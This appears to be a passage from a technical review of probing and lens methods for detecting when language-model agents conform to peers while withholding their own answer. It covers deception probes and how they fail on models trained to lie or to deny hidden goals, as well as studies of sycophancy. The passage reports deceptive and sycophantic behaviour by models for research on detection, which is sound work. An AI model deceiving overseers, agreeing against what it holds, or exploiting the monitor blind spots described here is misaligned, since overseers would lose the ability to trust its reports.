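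3. She fits the weights w and the constant b in p = σ(w·h + b). The term w·h multiplies every activation by its weight and adds up the results, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the sum into a probability. Fitting adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for the "wait" cases and close to 0 for the others.
4. She tests the probe on cases she kept out of training, preferably about other topics.

A probe with thousands of weights can fit almost any labels on a few hundred examples, so its accuracy on the training cases means little. Testing it on new topics is harder than testing it on new cases from the same topics, because a probe trained only on payment software may have learned patterns specific to payment software. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) ran both tests on a preference probe in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. Its predictions correlated with the preferences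 of the model Gemma-3-27B at 0.87 on new tasks and at 0.83 on tasks from topics left out of training. They also trained a probe on a separate text encoder, which represents what a task says but not how Gemma values it. That probe did worse, which indicates that Gemma's activations contained more than a description of the task.

The fitting method in step 3 is logistic regression. A simpler method averages the vectors in each class and subtracts one average from the other:

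w = μ₁ − μ₀

The probe then computes the score w·h for a new vector h and compares it with a threshold. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) uses both methods as baselines for detecting deception.

### Finding a direction without labels

Labels are a problem if nobody knows what the model holds. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed contrast-consistent search, which replaces labels with a rule of logic. The researcher takes a yes-or-no question and writes it out twice, once ending in "Yes" and once in "No". She collects the activations for both versions and subtracts the average of all the "Yes" vectors from each "Yes" vector, and likewise for "No", so that the probe can't simply read the last word. The probe then gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻, and training minimises

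(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

averaged over all questions. The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second prevents the probe from satisfying the first by answering 0.5 every time. With p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, compared with 0.25 if both are 0.5. The probe's final answer is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, here 0.85. The loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", so Burns and colleagues chose whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy.

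Across ten sets of questions, the method averaged 71.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers. In a further test that resembles group pressure, the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. The accuracy of the model UnifiedQA fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the probe's accuracy rose from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent.

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that a probe can minimize the loss without tracking what the model knows. For any property that some questions have and others lack, such as mentioning a banana, a probe has zero loss if it outputs p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the property is present and the reverse when it is absent.

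Their experiments showed that this happens in practice. They asked a model whether film reviews were positive, and told it that Alice was an expert whose answers everyone copied. They then added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion and could no longer classify the reviews. In a model trained to follow instructions, the effect was as clear only when Alice repeated her opinion emphatically. A unanimous group supplies that kind of repetition. Contrast-consistent search could therefore report the majority's answer as what the agent knows.

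Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, add a check on whether the probe contradicts itself when a claim is replaced by its opposite. A probe that gives a probability of 0.85 to a statement and 0.88 to its opposite fails the check. This can expose a probe that reacts to wording, but a probe that has learned Alice's opinion could pass, since she would not believe both a claim and its opposite.

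### Translating a layer into words

A lens needs neither labels nor a list of questions. After the last layer, a model rescales the residual stream and multiplies it by a fixed matrix, W_U, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same operations to the activations h of an earlier layer:

softmax(W_U norm(h))

Here norm is the rescaling, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities, giving a ranked list of tokens. The method assumes that the earlier layer represents information in the same way as the last one, which is roughly true of late layers but less true of earlier ones.

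Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for the difference with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens:

softmax(W_U norm(J h)), where J = E[∂h_final / ∂h]

Each entry of the matrix J measures how much a small change in one number at the earlier layer changes one number at the last layer. Gurnee and colleagues average these effects over 1,000 prompts and over the current and later tokens, so J reflects what an activation generally makes the model more likely to say, now or later. If J is the identity matrix, which leaves h unchanged, the J-lens is the same as the logit lens.

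In one demonstration, Claude Sonnet 4.5 concentrated on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting that hung crookedly. Partway through the word "crookedly", the J-lens ranked "orange" first across a range of layers. In the last few layers it ranked "edly" first, which was the rest of the word the model was writing. The last layers are therefore a poor place to look for a position an agent is withholding. The first third of the network is also a poor place to look, because the J-lens's ranked lists there are mostly unreadable.

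The J-lens covers only single tokens, so it could show "wait" but not "postpone until the payment test passes". A word can also appear in its list without being anyone's position, because mentioning a concept sometimes brought it up almost as strongly as asking the model to think about it. If the peers in a discussion keep saying "ship", finding "ship" in the list would be weak evidence that the agent had come to agree. Ni and Zou, who use the J-lens on agents that give in, avoid this problem by looking for a word that nobody in the discussion has said.

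### What the labels stand for

Trained probes differ mainly in what their labels represent. The table applies four kinds of probe to an agent that thinks the release should be delayed but tells the group to ship it.

| What the probe is trained to read | Label on a training example | Reading that suggests preference falsification | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth of a statement | whether the statement is true | "the release is ready" scores as false | the agent may sincerely hold a wrong answer |
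| Intent to deceive | whether the model was lying | a high score while the agent says "ship" | the agent may not represent going along as lying |
| The model's own answer | what it answers without peers | "wait" while the agent says "ship" | the probe may read the coming output |
| Preference between options | which option it chooses | waiting scores higher than shipping | choice and preference match in training |

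A probe for the model's own answer comes closest to measuring preference falsification as defined, because it identifies the position the model withholds. A deception probe would show only that the model's statement was deceptive. A low deception score would also be ambiguous, since the model might have been persuaded, or might still disagree but treat agreement as politeness.

Questions without a right answer, such as whether to display a banana or an apple, call for a preference probe rather than a truth probe. Gilg and colleagues had the language model Gemma choose between pairs of tasks thousands of times and worked out from its choices how much it valued each task. They then fitted û = w·h + b, where h is the model's activations and û is the predicted value. To test whether the model uses what the probe reads, they added a multiple of w to the activations for one task and subtracted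 it from those for the other. Gemma chose the first task about 1 per cent or 99 per cent of the time, depending on the direction of the change.

The same probe separated true statements from false ones, although the researchers had trained it only on choices between tasks. A high score could therefore mean that the model favours an option or that it represents a statement as true. The scores also shift when a prompt gives the model a different persona, which makes them harder to use on agents with assigned roles.

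### How well deception probes work

Researchers usually report a deception probe's performance as an AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest statement. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1. To use the probe, a developer also has to set a threshold and know how many lies the probe catches at a given rate of false alarms.

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, had a model complete simple facts under instructions to be honest or to deceive, then trained a logistic regression probe to distinguish the two conditions. They reported that it caught at least 96 per cent of lies with 1 per cent false alarms. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, cites AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 for the probe on other kinds of deception. When Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*,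 rebuilt it, they found that the released code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, although the probe classifies a response by its average score. With the threshold corrected, it caught 73.2 per cent of the lies in a role-playing test.

More recent probes also look better by AUROC than by the share of lies they catch. *AgentDecept* (2026) tests agents that use tools under pressure. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained larger probes on 152,980 transcripts. Their tests included models that deny having a hidden goal.

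| Test | AUROC | False alarms (per cent) | Lies caught (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing, threshold as first published | not given | 1 | 96 |
| Role-playing, threshold corrected | not given | 1 | 73.2 |
| Agents under pressure, strict threshold | 0.979 | 1 | 18.9 |
| Agents under pressure, looser threshold | 0.979 | 2 | 56.8 |
| Model denying a hidden sales goal | 0.997 | 2 | 94 |

Suppose a probe classified 1,000 statements, 50 of them false, at the rates in the fourth row. It would catch about 28 of the false statements and wrongly flag 19 honest ones. At the stricter threshold, it would catch about nine false statements and wrongly flag roughly as many honest ones. The *AgentDecept* probe used the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash while that model processed transcripts written by Gemini agents. It therefore detected how a model represents deceptive text it reads, and could not have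 detected anything that the Gemini agents represented but did not write.

Cooney and colleagues tested whether probes work on models that learned to lie in training. One of their models reasons that its user is a woman, uses feminine forms when it translates her sentences into French, and denies knowing her gender when asked. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies and the share of honest answers that a probe classifies correctly. Guessing scores 0.5. The Goldowsky-Dill probe had a median score of 0.85 on models prompted to lie, but 0.52 on the trained ones. A new probe, which reads the activations as the model answers "did you lie in the last message?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

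The thresholds, which the researchers had set on ordinary conversations, were partly at fault. Both probes still had an AUROC of 0.75 on the trained models, so they usually ranked lies above honest answers. The larger probes of Hollinsworth and colleagues had a median AUROC of 0.91 on a similar set of eight models, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. The researchers did just as well with a much simpler method, in which they asked the model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying a lie. An agent's output probabilities may therefore reveal a withheld position even when its answer does not.

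Agents that give in to peers are closer to the models prompted to lie, since the pressure is in their prompts. But nobody has told them to lie, whereas the Goldowsky-Dill probe was trained on a model that had been told to. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues trained 2,000 probes for *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) and found that the system prompts used in training explained 70.6 per cent of the variation in performance. Choosing the best probe for each type of deception raised the AUROC by 0.108 over the baseline, while the best single probe for all types raised it by 0.032. A probe for agents that give in should therefore probably be trained on examples of social pressure.

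Hollinsworth and colleagues tested something close to this. They kept only multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then tried to make it switch by giving it a hint about the answer key. They discarded responses that mentioned the key and counted a switched answer as deceptive. Their probe then judged the model's "yes" or "no" answer to a follow-up question, such as whether it would have given the same answer without the key. On the larger Qwen models, the probe was nearly always right, and so were the models' own output probabilities.

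This result doesn't distinguish preference falsification from persuasion. A model that trusted the answer key and sincerely changed its mind would also have answered differently without it. The probe could detect that the answer depended on the key, but not whether the model still believed its first answer.

### Beliefs about other players

Sobotka and colleagues looked for beliefs that three open models had formed for themselves about other players in games with hidden information. In a matrix game, the models had to work out an opponent's strategy from past moves. In a version of poker, they had to infer an opponent's card. In The Chameleon, every player except one knows a secret word, each gives a one-word clue, and all vote on who doesn't know it. The researchers trained linear probes to predict the hidden facts from the models' activations, and also asked the models directly.

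The probes were more accurate than the model's own reports in four of five comparisons. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, for which the researchers compared the activations with the model's representations of the candidate words instead of training a probe.

However, the beliefs were brittle. When a model only had to match an opponent's moves to one of two described strategies, the probes for the larger models were right more than 75 per cent of the time. When it had to do this separately for two kinds of round, their accuracy fell below 65 per cent. The opponent's first and latest moves were easier to read from the activations than those in the middle. The models also got worse at updating their beliefs as the games went on. The correlation between the changes in belief that the probes measured and the correct changes under probability theory fell to less than half its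 initial value by round 10 in the matrix games, and within three turns in the other games.

The beliefs also had only a modest effect on what the models did. When the researchers pushed the activations towards a different belief about an opponent's strategy, the model's play moved closer to play that fit that belief in about 70 per cent of matrix games, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

Another possible reason the probes did better than direct questions is that the researchers trained them on the correct answers to hundreds of games, while the model had to answer without such training. A probe may have learned to infer the opponent's card from clues in the activations that the model had never combined into a belief. Still, the same approach could help to measure pluralistic ignorance, because an agent in a discussion also has to estimate what the other participants know or believe. The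 results suggest that such a probe would work best early in a discussion and might miss an objection raised in the middle of a long one.

### When the held position and the output always match

The obvious way to train a probe for the answer an agent holds is to have the agent answer many questions alone and use its answers as labels. An agent answering alone states the answer it holds, so each label matches both what the agent holds and what it says. A researcher therefore can't tell from the training examples which of the two the probe has learned to detect.

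Suppose that a layer has only two activations. One represents the held position and is 1 for "wait" and −1 for "ship". The other represents the coming output and is 3 for "wait" and −3 for "ship". Agents answering alone then produce only two vectors, (1, 3) and (−1, −3). The difference of means is (2, 6), which is proportional to (1, 3), and logistic regression finds the same direction. With weights (1, 3), the probe scores an agent that says and holds "wait" at 1 × 1 + 3 × 3 = 10. An agent that holds "wait" but gives in and says "ship" has activations (1, −3), and scores

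1 × 1 + 3 × (−3) = −8

The negative score means "ship", so the probe has measured the agent's output. A researcher who trusted the score would conclude that the agent had been persuaded.

The result depends on the layer. If the position were the stronger signal, with activations of (3, 1) for "wait", the weights would be proportional to (3, 1). An agent that favored "wait" but gave in would have activations of (3, −1) and score 9 − 1 = 8, so the probe would correctly read its position as "wait". Both probes would be perfect on agents answering alone, so the usual test on held-out cases would not distinguish them.

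Jayabahu found this failure in a real model. A prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally but give a rival the opposite value. He used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B until it deceived every rival in the test, then trained a probe to read the secret bit from conversations with allies only. On conversations with rivals, the probe's AUROC at the last layer was 0.006, so its ranking was almost perfectly backwards. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations. The model had therefore kept the truth, although someone who saw only the first figure might conclude that it had erased it.

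With allies, the prescribed answer always matches the true bit, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing. With rivals, it is always the opposite, so the probe's AUROC for the truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer add up to 1, and a score of 0.006 on one means 0.994 on the other. At earlier layers, the same kind of probe read the truth correctly, as in the example with (3, 1).

### Breaking the tie

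Training the probe on cases where the held position and the output differ solves this problem. One way to create such cases is to tell an agent which answer to state, regardless of its own. In the example with two activations, an agent that holds "wait" but is told to say "ship" adds the vector (1, −3) to the training data, labelled "wait". An agent that holds "ship" but is told to say "wait" adds (−1, 3), labelled "ship". With equal numbers of all four vectors, the "wait" examples average (1, 0) and the "ship" examples average (−1, 0). The weights are now proportional to (1, 0), so an agent that holds "wait" but gives in and says "ship" scores 1, which correctly indicates "wait".

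If a share q of the examples are instructed answers that contradict the held position, the difference of means gives weights proportional to (1, 3(1 − 2q)). The probe then scores an agent that gives in correctly only if q is above 4/9 (about 44 per cent). Unless its settings heavily penalise large weights, logistic regression can work with a smaller share of these examples, because it keeps adjusting the weights while it still misclassifies any of them.

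Instructed answers are also useful for testing a method that needs no training. When Ni and Zou had a coordinator tell an agent which letter to report, their untrained readout of the answer letter ranked the agent's own letter first in 0 of 1,000 cases. The same readout would have missed every withheld answer in a discussion.

The word the agent is about to write can also match the label, even if the researcher has separated the position from the stated answer. Jayabahu prevented this by choosing new letters to stand for 0 and 1 in every trial. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked models whether they had answered accurately, after both honest and deceptive answers. "Yes" is true after an honest answer and false after a deceptive one, so a probe cannot detect lies from that word alone.

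In a group, a probe could also be reading the peers' answer, because an agent that gives in states the same answer as its peers. The following training set would separate the agent's own answer, its stated answer and its peers' answer when its own answer is "wait".

| Training example | Own answer | Peers' answer | Stated answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers alone | wait | none | wait |
| Follows an instruction, with no peers | wait | none | ship |
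| Stands firm against its peers | wait | ship | wait |
| Follows an instruction, with peers who share its view | wait | wait | ship |

Each row needs a counterpart with "wait" and "ship" exchanged. With equal numbers of all eight kinds, neither the peers' answer nor the stated answer predicts the label. The agent's own answer should also be wrong in about half the cases, so that the probe can't succeed by detecting which answer is correct. The set contains no agents that give in, which are the cases the researcher wants to use the probe on, because she doesn't know which answer they hold and so can't label them.

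A probe trained this way could still succeed by reading a copy of the agent's first answer, if that answer appears earlier in the prompt. In Jayabahu's game, the prompt states the bit, and probes trained on both allies and rivals could read it by layer 4. When Gemma had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers, a probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 only in later layers. The delay suggests that the probe was reading something the model had computed. With agents, researchers can take an equivalent precaution by removing the first answer from the prompt before reading the activations.

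A researcher comparing discussions under different amounts of pressure also has to decide whether to train a new probe for each. Jayabahu tried 14 versions of a prompt on Llama 3.1 8B and trained a new probe on each version's ally conversations. On conversations with rivals, these probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, as if some prompts had reversed the model's representation of the truth. A single probe trained on a separate reference prompt scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all 14 versions, so much of the apparent change came from retraining. But a fixed probe can fail when the task changes. Probes trained on prompts that stated the bit scored as low as 0.282 when the model had to work it out, while new probes reached 1.000. A researcher who studies several kinds of discussion therefore needs to report results from both fixed and new probes, and to repeat the test with instructed answers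 for each kind.

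## Where in the network the group's answer displaces the model's own

When a model gives in to its peers, their answer might replace its own in the activations, leaving no withheld position to falsify. Or the activations might keep the model's own answer while later layers produce the peers' answer, so a probe could still find the model's own. Researchers have looked for the switch between the two answers mainly in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers.

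### Swapping activations between two runs

Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, chose 400 multiple-choice questions on history, government and philosophy for which the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, given only the question, assigned the correct answer a probability above 0.8. They then added arguments from three other models for the same wrong answer, followed by a statement that all three agreed.

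Asked what Kant thought was the only thing good without qualification, the model picks D, "a good will", when it sees only the question, and A, "right action", after its peers argue for A. Activation patching shows where in the network the change arises.

1. The researcher runs the model on the question alone and saves the residual stream at the last token of every layer.
2. She runs it again with the peers' arguments, but at one layer she replaces the residual stream at the last token with the saved version.
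3. The remaining layers finish the computation, and she checks how far the probability of D recovers.
4. She repeats this for other layers.

If a researcher patches too early, later layers can still bring in the peers' answer, and the model outputs A again. The model outputs D when the patch comes after that answer has arrived, because the remaining layers do little to bring it back.

Peer pressure lowered the average probability of the correct answer by 0.764. Patching recovered none of this loss at layers 10 to 12, 38 per cent at layer 14, 87 per cent at layer 16, and about 96 per cent at layer 18 or above. The peers' answer therefore reaches the last token between layers 14 and 18. The range was the same in Mistral 7B, which also has 32 layers.

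This recovery does not show that the pressured model still represented D, because the patch copies D in from the other run. Kumarappan and Mujoo also tried to undo the effect of pressure without copying in the answer. They split the activations at layer 19 into many separate features and reset the 100 that pressure had changed most to their average values in undisturbed runs. The probability of the peers' answer fell by 21.9 points, but that of the correct answer rose by only 3.5, and most of the rest went to the other two wrong answers. If the model had still represented the correct answer intact, that answer should have gained more, although 100 features may not capture everything that pressure changed.

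Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Patching only the attention output in the critical layers restored much of the correct answer's probability, while patching only the feed-forward output had no measurable benefit. Attention had to play some role, since only attention can carry information from the peers' words to the last token. The feed-forward result is more informative, because those parts often supply facts but seem to play no part in the switch.

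Kumarappan and Mujoo also trained a probe to predict the correct letter, using the undisturbed runs, in which the model answered alone. On the pressured runs, the probe's accuracy at the last layer was 0.188, below the 0.25 expected from guessing. They interpret this as a sign that the wrong answer had replaced the right one. But because the probe was trained only on undisturbed runs, it may have detected the answer the model was about to give.

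### Who speaks and how many agree

A chat model's prompt labels each message as coming from the user, a tool, or the model itself. Kumarappan and Mujoo put the same three arguments under each label. They counted the wrong answer as having displaced the correct one if the model's activations at layer 25 were closer to those typical of the wrong answer. By this measure, the wrong answer displaced the correct one on 75.75 per cent of questions when the arguments were in a user's message, 97.75 per cent when they appeared as the model's own earlier replies, and 98 per cent when they appeared as a tool's output. Deliberately weak, almost nonsensical arguments lowered the figure for user messages to 30.25 per cent but left the other two above 90.

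The label also changed how much agreement the model needed, as a test with four peers shows.

| Peers arguing for the wrong answer | Gave in, user's message (per cent) | Gave in, model's own earlier replies (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 4 | under 13 | 6.5 |
| 3 of 4 | 12.75 | 60.25 |
| 4 of 4 | 80.25 | 97.5 |

When peers' statements appeared in a user's message, only unanimity had a large effect, even in groups of five and six. A developer who pastes such statements into an agent's prompt has to choose how to label them, and may unintentionally determine how easily a majority prevails.

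Much of the effect came from the line announcing agreement. Three anonymous arguments moved the model on 35.75 per cent of questions without this line and 81 per cent with it. Announcing that "3 out of 3 sources" agreed had more effect than announcing "100 out of 100", perhaps because the prompt contained only three arguments. Even a bare statement of the wrong answer, with no peers, moved the model on 64 per cent of questions, which fits Hu and Qu's finding that much conformity occurs without a speaker.

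When one of the three peers argued for the correct answer, the model gave in 54 to 73 percentage points less often, depending on the label. In a user's message, the rate fell from 75.75 to 5.25 per cent. A single sentence of dissent without reasons produced most of this effect. The result resembles Asch's finding about a truthful ally, but all of these dissenters named the correct answer, so the model may have copied it from them. Testing a dissenter who names a different wrong answer would show whether breaking unanimity is enough to make the model give in less often.

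These rates depend heavily on the model and the prompt. When the arguments were in a user's message, Gemma 2 9B gave in on 15.2 per cent of the questions it could answer and Qwen 2.5 7B on 8.3 per cent. The prompts ended with "The correct answer is (", which forced an immediate choice. Removing these words reduced how often Llama 3.1 8B gave in to four unanimous peers from 80 to 68 per cent. Roughly a sixth of the peers' arguments accidentally supported the correct answer, which lowered the rate. On the 264 questions without such arguments, the model gave in to three peers 85 per cent of the time.

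### Giving in without training to please

Base models, which have learned only to predict text, also give in to pressure. This behaviour therefore cannot originally come from training chat models on human ratings, a common explanation because those ratings reward agreement. Kumarappan and Mujoo compared base models with their chat versions across four model families and three kinds of pressure. The base model gave in at least as often as the chat version in 10 of 12 comparisons. When the arguments appeared as the model's own earlier replies, the base version of Qwen 2.5 7B gave in on 92 per cent of questions and the chat version on 38 per cent. Base models may have picked up conformity from the human text they learned to predict.

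Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, also found the mechanism in a base model, but they found that later training strengthened it. The ten heads that most strongly carry a user's opinion in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B had less than half as much effect in the base version. Both results can be true if chat training makes a model more responsive to its user and, in most of the families tested, less responsive to arguments from peers.

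### The case that the answer is gone

In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) asked three models medical exam questions and added a hint attributing a wrong answer to a first-year medical student, a third-year student, a chief resident or a board-certified physician. The physician's hint misled the models most and the first-year student's least. They then trained linear and non-linear probes on runs without hints to identify the correct answer. On questions where the physician's hint changed Gemma 2 9B's answer, the accuracy of both probes fell from above 0.9 to about 0.05 in the later layers. They conclude that the hint had erased the correct answer.

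This conclusion is stronger than the measurement supports. These probes, too, were trained only on runs in which the correct answer was also the answer the model was about to give, and using a non-linear probe instead of a linear one does not avoid this problem. To show that the correct answer is erased, the researchers would need to train probes on runs in which the model gives in to the group.

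One of their examples also suggests that a model can keep part of its original reasoning while changing its answer. Gemma 2 9B had to predict the urine values of a patient with diabetic ketoacidosis. It reasoned that bicarbonate would be low both with and without the physician's hint, but with the hint it chose an option in which bicarbonate was raised. In another example, Qwen3 8B changed its premise as well as its answer, attributing a caramel-like odour to a different disease that fitted the hinted answer.

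### The case that the model still registers the error

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, argues for override. Pandey asked whether a model that agrees with a user's false claim, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia, processes it as it would any other false statement. In 12 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, Pandey ranked attention heads by how much their output differed between users who were wrong and users who were right, and ranked them separately using false and true statements with no user present. Between 40 and 87 per cent of the top heads were the same in both rankings, depending on the model.

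Switching off the shared heads in Gemma 2 2B raised its agreement with mistaken users from 28 to 81 per cent, while its accuracy in judging facts stayed at about 70 per cent. Pandey concludes that models detect the user's error and agree anyway.

The experiment supports the first half of this conclusion better than the second. Pandey sorted the prompts by whether the user was right, not by whether the model went on to agree. Gemma 2 2B resisted most mistaken users, so much of the error signal may come from cases where it resisted. Switching off the heads made it agree more, which suggests that the signal helps it resist. The signal could therefore be weakest when the model gives in. A strong error signal in those cases would be evidence of override.

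A model could also represent that a claim is wrong without representing an alternative. For example, it could represent that Sydney is not Australia's capital without representing that Canberra is. This difference disappears in a vote between "ship" and "wait", because rejecting one answer leaves only the other.

### An answer that never reaches the last token

The choice between erasure and override assumes that the model's own answer is present at the last token before the pressure acts there. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, found little sign of this. They put a user's opinion, such as "I believe the right answer is B", before each question and used the logit lens to track the model's preference through the layers. Llama 3.1 8B strongly favoured neither the correct answer nor the user's in the first ten layers. It began to favour the user's answer over the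 correct one at around layers 16 to 19, and it never strongly favoured the correct answer.

Wang and colleagues also showed that patching in activations from runs without the user's opinion made the model agree with the user less. But they patched Llama at layer 32, the last one, where the activations almost directly determine the output. The result therefore doesn't show at which layer the opinion displaced the model's own answer.

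Chen and colleagues measured separately where in the network a user's opinion arrives and where the model retrieves an answer. They made two versions of each question, both of which changed the letter the model gave. In one, a user endorsed a wrong option. In the other, nobody gave an opinion, but the correct option had a different letter. When they patched activations from the original question into each version, the original letter began to recover at layer 17 in the relabelled version and at around layer 12 in the version with the opinion. The opinion therefore reaches the last token several layers before the model retrieves any answer. Attention heads in later layers then retrieve the user's option instead of the correct one. Replacing the output of four early heads cut agreement with the user from 100 to 13.5 per cent on questions where the model had switched to the user's option.

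They also trained probes on runs in which the model gave in, which avoids the main weakness of Joswin and colleagues' test. The early heads' output strongly encoded the user's answer but not the correct one, and the later heads' output encoded the answer the model went on to give. The probes covered only the most influential heads, so other parts of the network could still encode the correct answer.

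A different set of heads was active when the user only asked "Are you sure?" without suggesting an alternative. Several of them encoded the model's original correct answer while suppressing it. This looks more like override, but the model's first reply was still in the prompt, so the heads may have gotten the answer from there.

### How much the studies disagree

| Study | Source of pressure | Main measurement | Where the change appears in Llama 3.1 8B |
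|---|---|---|---|
| Kumarappan and Mujoo | several peers, after the question | patching | layers 14 to 18 |
| Wang and colleagues | a user, before the question | logit lens | layers 16 to 19 |
| Joswin and colleagues | an authority, after the question | logit lens, probes trained without hints | layer 17 |
| Chen and colleagues | a user | patching, probes trained on both kinds of run | opinion from 12, answer from 17 |
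| Pandey | a user | heads that respond to false claims | no single layer |

The location of the change explains little of the disagreement, because the four studies that located it in this model put it at nearly the same layers. The source of pressure explains some of it. Under pressure from a single user, Kumarappan and Mujoo's logit lens first showed the wrong answer ahead at layer 16 on science questions and at layer 27 on humanities questions. The humanities figure may be later partly because the model resisted the user on many of those questions.

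The larger difference is that Joswin and colleagues looked for the correct answer at the last token, while Pandey looked for a sign that the user's claim was false. Both findings could hold for the same model if it represents the claim as false but still fails to retrieve its own answer.

It also matters which token a researcher examines. These models process text from left to right, so later words cannot affect the activations at earlier tokens. When the question comes before the peers' arguments, those arguments cannot change what the model computed at the question's tokens. A probe at those tokens could recover what the model would have answered alone, but it could not detect preference falsification, because the activations there are the same whether the peers go on to persuade the model or merely make it comply. To detect falsification, a probe would have to find the original answer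 in activations that the model computes after reading the peers' arguments.

### Preferences and motives

Most of this evidence comes from questions with a right answer, and it may not carry over to preferences. Pandey found that agreement on contested opinions involved many of the same heads, but their outputs pointed in a direction almost unrelated to the one for factual errors. Switching off these heads had small and inconsistent effects. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B represents factual and opinion sycophancy fairly distinctly, while Gemma 3 12B represents them more similarly. A probe trained on factual questions might therefore work for preferences in one model and fail in another.

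Bito and colleagues tested whether a model's activations during their banana-or-apple vote reflect its motive for conforming. In Llama 3.1 70B, they subtracted the activations under a secret ballot from those under a named ballot to get a direction for normative pressure. They got a direction for informational pressure in the same way, by comparing peers who had seen the room with peers who had not. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. For these two, it was below zero up to about layer 25 and rose sharply in the last five layers, where the model prepares its vote.

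If this result holds up, a probe in the earlier layers might distinguish compliance from persuasion without finding the original answer. But the two directions come from different sentences, one about the ballot and the other about wall colour and lighting, which would probably produce different early activations whatever the motive. To check this, one could test whether the direction for a named ballot resembles the one for a performance review, since both are normative.

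The analysis also covers only one model, which already voted with its peers every time under the named ballot. Bito and colleagues describe the analysis as ongoing, and it measures similarity without changing the activations. Adding each direction to the activations of a model that sometimes votes against its peers would show whether that direction affects its vote.

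## A test for premises retained by agents that give in

Ni and Zou gave agents multiple-choice questions and first looked for each agent's original answer in its activations at the point where it named its letter. Among agents that gave in to their peers, the original letter ranked first only about 6 per cent of the time. Taken alone, this suggests that the peers had persuaded nearly all of them.

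But the method failed Ni and Zou's control. When a coordinator dictated the letter, the agent's own letter ranked first in 0 of 1,000 cases, so the 6 per cent figure is not evidence for or against persuasion.

### Reading the step before the answer

They then looked for a premise of the answer instead of the answer. To name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, a model has to work out that the church is in Spain and that Spain's capital is Madrid. If an agent gives in to peers who all say "Rome", but its activations still represent Spain while it says "Rome", it is still computing the first step towards "Madrid". Nobody in the discussion has said "Spain" and the agent isn't about to say it, so the reading can't just reflect the conversation or the agent's next word.

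A discussion runs as follows.

1. The agent completes the statement alone and says "Madrid". Ni and Zou drop the questions that it gets wrong.
2. One, three or five scripted peers all complete the statement with "Rome", in the same words.
3. A moderator asks the agent to complete the statement again. Its first answer is still in the prompt.
4. At the last token before the agent's new answer, the researchers apply the J-lens, which translates a middle layer's activations into words, and the simpler logit lens for comparison.

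This last token comes after the peers' statements, so their pressure can affect what the model computes there. The peers' wrong answer, Italy in this example, comes from another true fact, about a landmark in that country. A third fact supplies a control answer, such as Norway, that plays no part in the discussion.

At each layer, Spain scores 1 if it is among the lens's 100 highest-ranked tokens and 0 otherwise. This is a demanding test because the models' vocabularies contain between 128,256 and 262,144 tokens. The researchers score Norway in the same way, subtract its score from Spain's, and average the results over layers and agents. For example, if Spain is in the top 100 at seven of eight layers and Norway at none, that agent's score is 7/8, or 0.875. A score of 0 means that Spain appeared no more often than Norway. Because the premise can appear at some of an agent's layers and not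 at others, an average of 0.85 does not mean that 85 per cent of agents retained it.

Ni and Zou ran the test on four models with openly available weights. For each model, they used a development set of questions to choose the layers and question types, then recorded these choices and their hypotheses before collecting any test data. They also split the questions by premise, so if Spain was the premise of a development question, it was not the premise of any test question.

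### How much the agents retained

The table gives the results with three peers. The scores cover only agents that gave in.

| Model | Layers read | Gave in (per cent) | Premise score, J-lens | Premise score, logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 23–30 of 32 | 8 | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 52–55 of 64 | 39 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 32 and 34–40 of 42 | 25 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17–23 of 32 | 90 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

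All four J-lens scores are statistically above zero, but Llama's is negligible. Qwen3.5-4B rarely gave in, and when it did, it usually retained its premise. Its score is based on only 54 agents with 18 different premises. The 95 per cent interval, adjusted for the repeated premises, is 0.67 to 0.92.

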